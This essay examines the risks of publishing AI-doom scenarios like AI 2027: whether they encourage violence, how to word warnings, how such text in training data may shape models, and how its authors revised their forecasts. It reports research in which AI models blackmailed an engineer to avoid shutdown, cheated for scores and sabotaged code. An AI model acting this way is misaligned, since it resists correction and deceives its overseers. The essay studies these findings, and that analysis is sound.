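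Abrams chose these examples because they were violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. She cites a poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone. To find out whether the belief makes violence more likely, researchers would have to compare people who hold it with similar people who don't.

Even a very weak effect could matter if enough people read a warning. Suppose a warning reaches 50 million people and moves one in 25 million of them to attack someone. The expected number of attacks is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. The violence would be foreseeable in that sense, although nobody could say who the attackers would be. But the same arithmetic applies to reports on pandemics, wars and abortion, and we don't usually ask people to stop discussing those subjects.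 So besides asking whether violence is foreseeable, an author needs to ask what the warning achieves and whether different words would convey the same information with less risk.

thezvi argues that people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so. He condemns violence as immoral and ineffective, and says it would still be immoral if it worked. In his view, critics who tell people to stop promoting the idea of extinction are asking for silence whether or not the idea is true. He rejects the phrase "stochastic terrorism", which critics use for speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely, and quotes a writer who calls the charge unfalsifiable. The complaint is fair when people use the phrase after an attack to blame whoever they already disliked. But an experiment could test whether a particular warning makes its readers more tolerant of violence,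 so the underlying claim is not beyond evidence.

AI executives have given the same warnings. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls that Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. In 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer finds that request hollow, partly because OpenAI has lobbied against several laws that would regulate it. Altman's record makes his request less credible, but it does not show that the warnings are harmless. Some readers may take the risk of extinction more seriously because the people building AI talk about it.

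Lehane also has an interest here, since OpenAI would benefit if people worried less about its products. He complains that extreme predictions about AI have not come true. That is a reason to doubt the predictions, but it is not evidence either way about whether they cause violence.

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Abrams says AI leaders must be open about risks, and thezvi says anyone whose words turn up in an attacker's writing should examine them carefully. They disagree mainly about whether saying "AI could kill everyone" is itself dangerous. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can make extremism worse. If he is right, persuading authors to keep quiet could also do harm.

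### From high stakes to extreme action

Some people on social media tell those who fear extinction from AI that they would turn to violence if their fear were sincere. thezvi collects several examples, including one that calls assassination "clearly justified" for anyone who holds these beliefs. A simple calculation can make this argument look persuasive. Suppose a reader thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that attacking a company would reduce this to 9.9 per cent. On those assumptions, the attack would save an expected 8 million lives, far more than it would take.

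The argument's weak point is its claim that the attack would reduce the risk at all. Companies can replace an injured executive, and their rivals would carry on. Governments might give the companies more protection and treat peaceful critics as dangerous. Some of this happened in April, when Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, travelled to Washington to prepare for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but had to spend part of her time answering questions about the attack.

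If the reader thinks an attack has a 55 per cent chance of raising the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 45 per cent chance of lowering it by the same amount, the expected result is 800,000 extra deaths. The enormous stakes that seemed to justify the attack are then an equally strong reason against it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, says that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones".

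The reader should also doubt his own estimate. Many people share his fear and have studied the problem for years, and almost all of them reject violence. Their restraint is evidence that he has made a mistake, as with the unilateralist's curse. Panic, isolation and illness can make someone feel more certain while worsening his judgement, so he can't treat his confidence as a sign that he is right.

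The same reasoning would also permit attacks on people like him, because both sides can cite a large number of lives they expect an attack to save. Some supporters of faster AI development argue that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Gary Marcus says an investor called for violence against him.

Many people would reject the calculation altogether. Philosophers use the term "side constraints" for limits on what we may do to others that hold even when breaking them would produce a better result. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. By the same principle, the reader may not burn down someone's home to reduce a risk to everyone else.

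A defender of violence could answer that most people make exceptions to side constraints in extreme cases, and that nothing is more extreme than extinction. He would still have to show that the violence would prevent extinction, which brings back the doubts about effectiveness. He might also appeal to the right to defend other people, but defensive force is normally acceptable only against an imminent attack, when the force would probably stop it and nothing milder would. Attacking an executive because of what his company's future products might do meets none of these conditions.

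An author can therefore believe that extinction is likely and consistently oppose violence. She shouldn't have to prove her sincerity by denouncing every attack in her critics' preferred words. But the 2019 guidelines already recommend that writers check for destructive conclusions, and she can explain in a sentence or two why likely extinction doesn't justify violence. She should say that violence is wrong as well as ineffective, because a reader who is told only that it doesn't work may look for a more effective kind.

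### Giving readers something to do

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He said that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to Forlini, the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making its AI systems act as people intend, agreed with him and said the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was more than 10 per cent.

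Forlini complained that Coxon gave ordinary readers nothing to do. He named no project to stop or law to pass, and gave no example of a company ignoring a warning. She thought the post was more likely to cause anxiety than change. She also credited him for giving up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and for making it easier for other researchers to speak.

Coxon's appeal was mainly to other researchers at AI companies, whom he urged to consider demanding different conditions. The request was sensible for researchers, who could act on it, but of no use to most of the people who eventually saw the post. He evidently wanted to reach those people too, since he gave interviews the same day.

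It is sometimes acceptable to warn of a danger without offering a remedy. A researcher may know that a company is being reckless without knowing how to write a good law, and if she waits until she does, the public may hear about the problem too late. A made-up remedy is no better than none. Telling readers that they can prevent extinction by sharing a post is dishonest, and they may feel worse when they realise they were misled.

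A more modest duty would be to tell each main group of readers what they can do and how much difference it might make. An engineer can raise concerns at work or refuse a project, and a voter can ask a candidate about a particular bill. An author who thinks a voter's influence is small can say so and add that most people don't need to rearrange their lives because of her story. If she wants to keep her forecast separate from her politics, she can put the suggestions on a linked page.

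Lawful action may also help to prevent violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Platformer similarly argues that people are less likely to turn to violence if they can control AI companies by voting. Both ideas are plausible, but the April case is a reason not to rely on them. The accused man had already found two groups that offered peaceful things to do, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

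Trippenbach and colleagues doubt whether extinction messages produce sustained public action, but the fear that such messages radicalise people could still be justified. A warning might leave nearly everyone unmoved, worry some people and severely affect a handful. We could learn almost nothing about that handful from the average response in a survey of about a thousand people.

### The precedent of suicide reporting

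Journalists have guidelines on reporting suicide, and researchers have tested whether following them makes a difference. In the mid-1980s, suicides on Vienna's underground railway rose sharply while newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention asked journalists to give the deaths less prominence and to avoid sensational language and details of the method, and most papers changed their reporting. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck found that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than three quarters between the first and second halves of that year, and then stayed low.

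Later research supports the evidence from this one city, which could have had another cause. In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent after news of a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30 per cent. There was no clear rise after reports of suicide in general. So the way journalists tell these stories seems to matter more than whether they mention the subject. In a 2022 review of randomised trials, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that stories of people who had recovered from a crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable readers.

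The findings apply best to news about attacks. Reporters can leave out an attacker's methods, avoid making him look like a hero and decline to reprint his manifesto. They should certainly not publish his target's address. According to thezvi, the San Francisco Standard published Altman's address when it reported the second incident at his home.

Guidelines for reporting on suicide apply less well to scenarios, because the research behind them is largely about imitation, in which a vulnerable person reads about someone similar and does the same thing. A reader of AI 2027 sees governments and companies making mistakes that an individual could not imitate. The exception would be a scenario in which a lone saboteur saves the world by destroying a data centre, since it gives the reader someone to copy and a reason to copy him.

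Researchers would also struggle to test whether guidelines reduce AI-related violence, because it is so rare. Suppose there are four attacks a year on average, and only two in the year after authors adopt new guidelines. If attacks are independent, a year with two or fewer would occur about 24 per cent of the time even if the guidelines had no effect. Anxiety and fatalism are common enough to measure in a trial, so guidelines on wording could at least be based on evidence about them.

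### Choosing the words

thezvi wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think it is accurate, and to stop saying after an attack that the companies brought it on themselves. He would still let them call superintelligence a threat to humanity's existence and give their odds of extinction. The distinction is useful because it leaves the whole warning intact. Readers who learn that a project has a one in ten chance of killing them know how bad it is without hearing that a particular person deserves punishment.

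The table applies this to phrases an author might be tempted to use. The replacements are invented, and their figures are placeholders for the author's own.

| Tempting phrase | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Their chief executive is a mass murderer" | Makes one person the target | "We think the company's plan has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone" |
| "We have two years left" | Turns odds into a deadline | "We think there is a 1 in 5 chance of losing control of AI within two years" |
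| "Nobody is coming to save us" | Tells a frightened reader that it all depends on him | "Few officials work on this, and more people are joining them" (if true) |
| "We must stop them by any means" | Appears to permit violence | "We want a law requiring outside inspectors, and here is the bill" |
| "It is time to act" | Leaves the reader to choose the action | "If you live in California, you can ask your senator to support this bill" |
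| "Violence would only backfire" | Sounds like a complaint about tactics | "Attacking people is wrong, and it would also make this problem harder to solve" |

The plot needs the same care. If inspectors or engineers prevent the disaster, readers see that there are lawful ways to stop it. An author who thinks nobody would prevent it can still show when somebody could have.

Readers who become frightened need a separate note before the most disturbing chapter, so they can decide whether to stop there. It might read: "The next part describes the deaths of most people on Earth. You can skip it and still follow our argument. If worry about AI is keeping you awake or making it hard to work, talk to someone you trust or to a doctor. If you are thinking of hurting yourself or anyone else, contact a crisis line or the emergency services now."

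## AI systems as readers of the scenario

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which probably includes scenarios such as AI 2027. Some researchers worry that stories in which AI turns on people make these models more likely to act that way. If they are right, a scenario written to help prevent a catastrophe could make one slightly more likely, even if every human reader understood it.

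### How a story could affect a model

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. To predict how a story continues, the model has to learn how different kinds of characters usually behave, including AI characters. In post-training, the developer teaches it to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. When people use the model, it often receives an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant", which casts it as one of those characters. If the AIs in its training text usually lie to avoid being switched off, lying may be a likely continuation in a similar situation.

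Models can also apply a general statement to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on text stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When users told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout (2025), raised the concern that training AI models on predictions of misaligned AI could make them misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", but that the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that much of the bad behaviour in tests closely resembled what people had already predicted online. He acknowledges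 that the predictions may simply have been right, or that researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect.

### Models trained on different portrayals of AI

To separate these explanations, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the documents about AI removed. Others were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well when the stakes were high. These documents usually made up about 1 per cent of the total.

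The researchers then gave the models thousands of imaginary situations, each with two actions to choose from. The misaligned action typically helped an AI to gain power or avoid being shut down, for example. They based one question on a passage in AI 2027 in which an AI system designs its successor. The model had to choose whether to make the successor follow the developers' goals or its own.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "Late" means the researchers added the synthetic documents only in a final billion tokens of training, where they made up half the text.

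| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 31% |
| Ordinary text, plus badly behaved AI throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Ordinary text, plus badly behaved AI late | 74% | 46% |
| Ordinary text, plus well-behaved AI throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Ordinary text, plus well-behaved AI late | 1% | 15% |

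Existing writing about AI made the untreated model worse by 14 percentage points. Post-training narrowed that gap to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the instruction given with the question.

When Tice and colleagues spread the extra documents about badly behaved AI throughout training, the rate rose by only 6 points, and it did not rise on a separate set of questions for which nobody had written matching documents. After post-training, that model was better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But adding about a tenth as many documents late in training had a much larger effect, which post-training did not remove.

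A scenario that a developer collects with the rest of the web is more like the documents spread throughout training, which is fairly reassuring. However, developers often save higher-quality text for the later stages and might think a carefully written scenario belongs there.

These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each condition, and their post-training left out some methods that large companies use. They also wrote the synthetic documents to match most of the test questions, although the documents about well-behaved AI helped on the unmatched questions too.

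In one comparison, researchers found that long stories about kind and trustworthy AI improved AI behaviour much less than short documents about what an AI should do in a particular situation. They suspect that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery. By the same reasoning, a frightening novel might do less harm than a dense article about deceptive AI, but they did not test frightening novels. AI 2027 falls between the two, because it breaks up its plot with explanations of its AI systems' goals.

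### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported simulations in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to the company's *Teaching Claude why*. *Agentic misalignment* said that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use at that point. In May 2026 the company wrote on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ..." (Euronews, 2026).

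Anthropic's researchers gave a more careful explanation than the post on X, which mentions only the stories and so puts the blame on other people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But they also blame their own post-training for allowing the bad behaviour to appear. Most of its safety examples were ordinary conversations, whereas the blackmail test had the model act on its own with tools such as email.

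Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through further training. Stories helped more here than in Tice and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the narrators in Anthropic's stories explained why the AI made its choices, or because the models were more capable. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts, so outsiders cannot easily compare the two results by model size.

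These experiments show that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, since good stories could help whatever the cause. To find out, Anthropic would have had to remove the science fiction from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test. Tice and colleagues did something like this with their filtered model, but only on a small scale and with multiple-choice questions.

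Anthropic says no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had trained both on similar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes other failures in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

### The authors' defence

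The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, responded to this criticism in 2025, before either set of experiments came out. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training affects a model's values much more than pretraining does. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developers wanted and seemed to share their interest in animal rights, a topic few people on the web write about.

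That example now looks weak, because Claude Opus 4 is the model with the 96 per cent blackmail rate. A commenter on the post offered a better explanation, suggesting that an AI in a situation very unlike its post-training would fall back on characters from its pretraining. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion.

The AI Futures Project's stronger evidence comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that it cheated to get high scores on its tasks, and it became more likely to cheat. Simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group also expects developers to rely increasingly on training that rewards models for completing difficult tasks, which it thinks could teach a model to pursue success and power regardless of what it had read. If so, stories will matter less in future, but only because this training will have become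 a worse problem.

Finally, the group objects that nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on odd details of what it has read. It compares this to locking ourselves in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything anyone has ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley. The group is right that the solution is needed in the AI itself, but this does not show that the writing is harmless in the meantime.

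Turner agrees with the group about free discussion more than his title suggests. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Turner's post, Kokotajlo asked for a prominent disclaimer that people should still discuss how AI could go wrong. Turner called this too defensive, but added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubted that authors could make much difference by censoring themselves. He also said that public discussion would have a downside if the effect proved strong and developers did nothing about it.

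Another commenter argued that writing about misaligned AI could be a mistake only if text about misalignment were dangerous and ordinary human text were safe. Even then, the commenter said, *2001: A Space Odyssey* has already introduced the danger. The argument works against a total ban, but it treats the danger as all or nothing. Each new document could still add a little risk, even though the film already exists.

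### How much one scenario adds

Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 50 billion tokens related to AI. A scenario of 50,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, would be one millionth of that. As a rough estimate, if every token contributed equally to the 14-point difference between the first two models, the scenario would account for 0.000014 percentage points. A thousand times as much text in copies, summaries and arguments about it would account for 0.014 points.

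The late-training result gives a higher estimate. About 500 million tokens raised the rate by 29 points, so 50,000 tokens would add about 0.003 points and a thousand times as much would add about 3. A 3-point increase would be serious, but the estimate assumes that a developer put all this text into the last stage of training and that all of it described AI behaving badly. All of these figures are also for models before post-training.

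The AI Futures Project is therefore probably right to call one more story "a drop in the ocean". It has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on trusting the project.

The estimate could be wrong for a text that a model connects with itself. Transformer reports that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because the company had published transcripts of the experiments. Anthropic needed extra training measures to stop this behavior. A footnote to the AI Futures Project's post mentions an expert who was more worried about documents that name a specific model than about general stories about AI. Scenario authors can avoid most of this risk by inventing names for their AI systems and by not imitating the transcripts of real ones.

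### Remedies and who must act

Some of the remedies are open to authors, but the most effective ones need developers.

| Remedy | Who must act | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Author, then developer | Almost nothing | Developers can ignore it, and retellings lose it |
| Filtering | Developer | Loses useful text about AI | Misses some documents |
| Labelling text as good or bad examples | Developer | Sorting the text and changing the training | Little evidence so far |
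| Adding favourable portrayals | Developer, or authors in large numbers | Writing or generating the text | Ordinary stories may do little |
| Withholding the scenario | Author | Loses its value to human readers | Leaves all the other stories in place |

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that an author puts in a document. Developers can search for the string and exclude every page that contains it from their training text. Researchers have mainly used such strings to keep test questions out of training text. An author could also try to block the programs that collect web pages, as a commenter on Turner's post recommended, though some ignore such requests. Either method would leave news reports about the scenario in the training text, so a chatbot might learn about the scenario only from inaccurate accounts.

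Developers can filter training text without authors' cooperation, but filtering is imprecise. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3 per cent of their main training text, including a lot of harmless material about AI. People also want to use AI systems to study how other AI systems fail, which is harder for a system that has read nothing about such failures. A filter that checks one document at a time may also not be enough. In a summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that models can infer a whole character from clues that look harmless separately.

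Labelling would keep the text in the training data but mark which examples the model should avoid. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problem documents, while a model trained on labels may also recognise unlabelled bad examples.

Favourable portrayals of AI had the largest effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and developers could add them to the training data without removing anything. The models scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in tests of general ability. Many of the portrayals showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which may explain why adding them worked better than removing text about AI.

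Outsiders have tried to supply such stories cheaply. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the announcement of a $5,000 grant for about 5,000 novels in which AI goes well. The announcement's author had helped write the AI Futures Project's sceptical post. Hyperstition AI, the project behind the novels, has since released them along with 40,000 short stories, according to a post shared by Chris Lakin. Long stories did poorly in the comparison, so a developer would probably do better to generate short, specific documents itself.

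Developers have the main responsibility for how scenarios affect their models. They choose the training text, they can measure its effects, and they would have to deal with a century of stories about murderous robots even if nobody published another scenario. It is reasonable to ask authors to add a marker string and avoid naming real models, because both take only a few minutes. But the loss to human readers from withholding a useful scenario would far outweigh any plausible improvement in a model's behaviour.

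## Correcting misreadings and revising the record

A developer can retrain an AI system that has learned the wrong thing from a scenario. Human readers are harder to reach, because most of them never see a correction. An author may also need to explain both what she originally claimed and what she thinks now, and a news report can easily confuse the two. AI 2027's authors complained about this confusion in January 2026.

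### Five reports about a changed forecast

The AI Futures Project released a new computer model of AI progress on 31 December 2025. On 27 January, after several news outlets had covered the model, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a clarification. They objected to articles in five outlets and described three mistakes. The table shows which outlets made which mistakes, according to the AI Futures Project. A dash means the group did not make that complaint.

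| Outlet | Implied that the authors were confident about 2027 | Compared an old modal year with a different kind of date | Presented a result from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | – | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | – | – |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Washington Post | – | Yes, in two ways | Yes |

The group is one side of this dispute, but two of the headlines support its first complaint. Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". It treated a story as a firm prediction and also gave the wrong year, since the AI systems do not kill people until 2030 even in AI 2027's worse ending. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", which nobody in the group claims to know. The Guardian's headline was fairer. It said an expert had delayed his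 timeline for AI's "possible" destruction of humanity, and Kokotajlo had moved his dates later.

The second mistake made the change look bigger than it was. After the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. If a year given alone means the middle of that year, as the group assumes in its own graph, the shifts were about two and a half years and three and a half years. Someone who compared the year in the scenario's title with Lifland's new median would have found a delay of about eight years. The Washington Post's headline, which the AI Futures Project gives as "The world has a few more years", was about right on the size of the change but not on what the authors had promised.

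The third mistake involved the default results on the model's website, which were not strictly Lifland's forecast either. He expected AGI about 1.5 years earlier than the model projected, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

### What the group changed

The group changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results first. It had added an explanatory note to AI 2027's foreword in November, but the note didn't prevent January's mistakes, perhaps because reporters writing about a new model saw no reason to reread the foreword to an old story.

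The clarification's most useful addition was a dated record of the two main authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, fell to 2030 by November 2020, and stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024. They acknowledge that they inferred the 2070 figure from a 30 per cent chance Kokotajlo had once given for 2040, and Lifland admits he has forgotten exactly why he moved from 2050 to 2038.

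This record shows that the supposed delay returned Kokotajlo to roughly his 2020 date, although that forecast was for a "point of no return", not AGI. Readers should be cautious about a median that has moved by 40 years within a few years, and an author who publishes only her latest figure hides this instability from them.

The group accepted some blame for the second mistake, because it had not shown its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. It also said that others had struggled to follow how its views had changed, which suggests careless reporting was only part of the problem.

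Getting the articles corrected was harder. In the comments on a copy of the clarification, someone replying for the AI Futures Project said the group had written to each outlet's contact address. Only one outlet answered, and it denied that anything was wrong. A commenter who had helped with a similar case advised the group to write to the reporters and their editors directly.

### The forecasts since January

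Nine weeks after the clarification, the group moved its dates earlier again. The table lists two milestones separately. The first is an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second is AGI, which here means TED-AI, the group's top-expert standard.

| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
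|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

All the dates are medians. The AGI figures for April 2026 are based on the group's statement that these medians had moved about 1.5 years sooner. The August row is based on the group's summary of its forecasts as a whole. The coding columns are blank for April 2025 because the group was then forecasting a "superhuman coder", a somewhat harder milestone.

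The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. METR, which measures the length of task that AI systems can complete, had revised its measurements and tested newer systems. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first reason is largely new data and the second is a change of judgement about the same milestone, so readers can reasonably trust them to different degrees.

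By April, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was only about a year later than it had been when AI 2027 appeared. Anyone who had read only the January headlines would have been wrong about which way his forecast was moving.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines. They also admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments or other non-technical causes slowing AI down, a problem they had not mentioned in January. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but in practice the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. From August, their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

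The dates in the table are not strictly comparable, because nobody can be sure which of the earlier ones allowed for a slowdown. Readers are also likely to miss the new condition, because a reporter who writes that Kokotajlo gives AGI even odds by some year will drop it unless the group repeats it next to every date. If people take the group's advice and slow AI down, AGI could arrive much later than forecast, and this would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

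The AI Futures Project's list of posts shows no newer forecast by early October, although Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

### Grading the story

Forecasters can also check a scenario against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, if a test score rises from 20 to 46 in a year instead of to the predicted 60, it has gained 26 points rather than 40, or 65 per cent of the predicted gain. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

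The overall figure conceals large differences. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story, while progress in "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software, scored only 17 per cent. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing. A METR study published after AI 2027 had suggested that AI was helping programmers less than the group believed. By late 2025, uplift had reached only about the level the group had originally assumed for the start of that year, so the AI Futures Project considers the grade arguably too harsh. However, readers in April 2025 relied on the starting point as well as the trend, so the grade should reflect any overstatement of what AI could already do.

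In August the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. It calculated that at 75 per cent of that pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the increase from 65 per cent may come from changes to the test, because the group had dropped some of the 2025 predictions and begun to grade uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public. An additional August score using February's list would have made it easier to tell how much AI progress had sped up.

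The August assessment openly admits errors in the story. AI 2027, in a chapter called "China Wakes Up", has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority by mid-2026. The group says this does not seem to have happened. This error matters more than a wrong prediction of a test score, since critics had complained that the plot encouraged a race with China. The group's largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and it wonders whether it should have chosen a better measure. It may be right, but forecasters are more likely to look for faults in a measure when it shows they were wrong, so they should keep the old score beside any new one.

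Some other forecasters set firmer rules for themselves. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), which covers the forecasts in an annual review of the AI industry, gives a short reason for each verdict. It never edits a prediction's original wording or quietly revises a verdict. Of ten forecasts made in 2025, it grades two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. It warns readers to treat the "partials" with suspicion, because the publishers grade their own work.

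An outsider has less reason to grade a scenario generously than its own writers do. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. It also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so that the essay's supporters could not later accuse the grader of changing the criteria. The AI 2027 team could invite someone to grade their scenario in the same way.

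### Correcting the model

The newspapers misreported what the group had claimed. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, challenged the claims themselves by posting a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates on the Effective Altruism Forum.

One of titotal's main objections was to a curve on which each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so within four years AI can complete tasks of any length, however short the tasks it starts with. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely year for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The group had given the curve a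 probability of about 40 per cent and treated the 10 per cent figure as certain.

A peculiar curve can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the group had other reasons to expect progress to speed up. But titotal also showed that a very different curve fitted the past measurements about as well and gave far slower progress after 2028, so the dates depended heavily on which curve the group had chosen.

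The critique also revealed that the group had been sharing a graph as if it showed the scenario's prediction, when it did not come from the model. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model's results.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it. He and Kokotajlo then conceded several mistakes, promised to fix them, and paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people for finding errors. They still maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but Lifland later added a note saying that it plausibly would, and his own median had moved by July.

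Lifland apologised for putting a revised model on the website without announcing it, which meant visitors could find new results with no explanation of why the old ones had gone. titotal also had to make a correction, after accusing Lifland's group of leaving a number out of its documents and then finding it in a table. titotal apologised and kept the original accusation visible in an edit.

This exchange went much better than the one with the newspapers. Both sides understood the model and dealt with each other directly, and the group had agreed beforehand to pay for corrections. But it took place mostly on forums for people who already followed the subject. The people titotal had seen basing life decisions on the model may not read forum comments, so the place to reach them was the scenario's own page.

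### Baum's case for prevention

Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) surveys ways of dealing with falsehoods about superintelligence. He calls it the first extended study of the subject, and discusses five ways to prevent misinformation:

- Educate people whose views reach large audiences. Climate scientists did this with television weather presenters, many of whom doubted global warming.
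- Make falsehoods costly to the reputations of those who spread them. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about the harm that a bad rating from fact-checkers could do them.
- Put pressure on companies that spread misinformation, for instance through their own employees.
- Steer journalists towards questions that are really open, such as how governments should regulate AI.
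- Punish deception by law. Baum doubts that this would work for superintelligence, because the American case against the tobacco companies took from 1999 to 2009 and the facts about AI change much faster.

For falsehoods that have already spread, he suggests building and publicising agreement among experts. He also recommends reassuring people about whatever the truth seems to threaten, such as their pride in their work, and explaining in detail why a claim is wrong and what is right. He includes "inoculation", or warning people about a false claim before they meet it, although that is really a kind of prevention.

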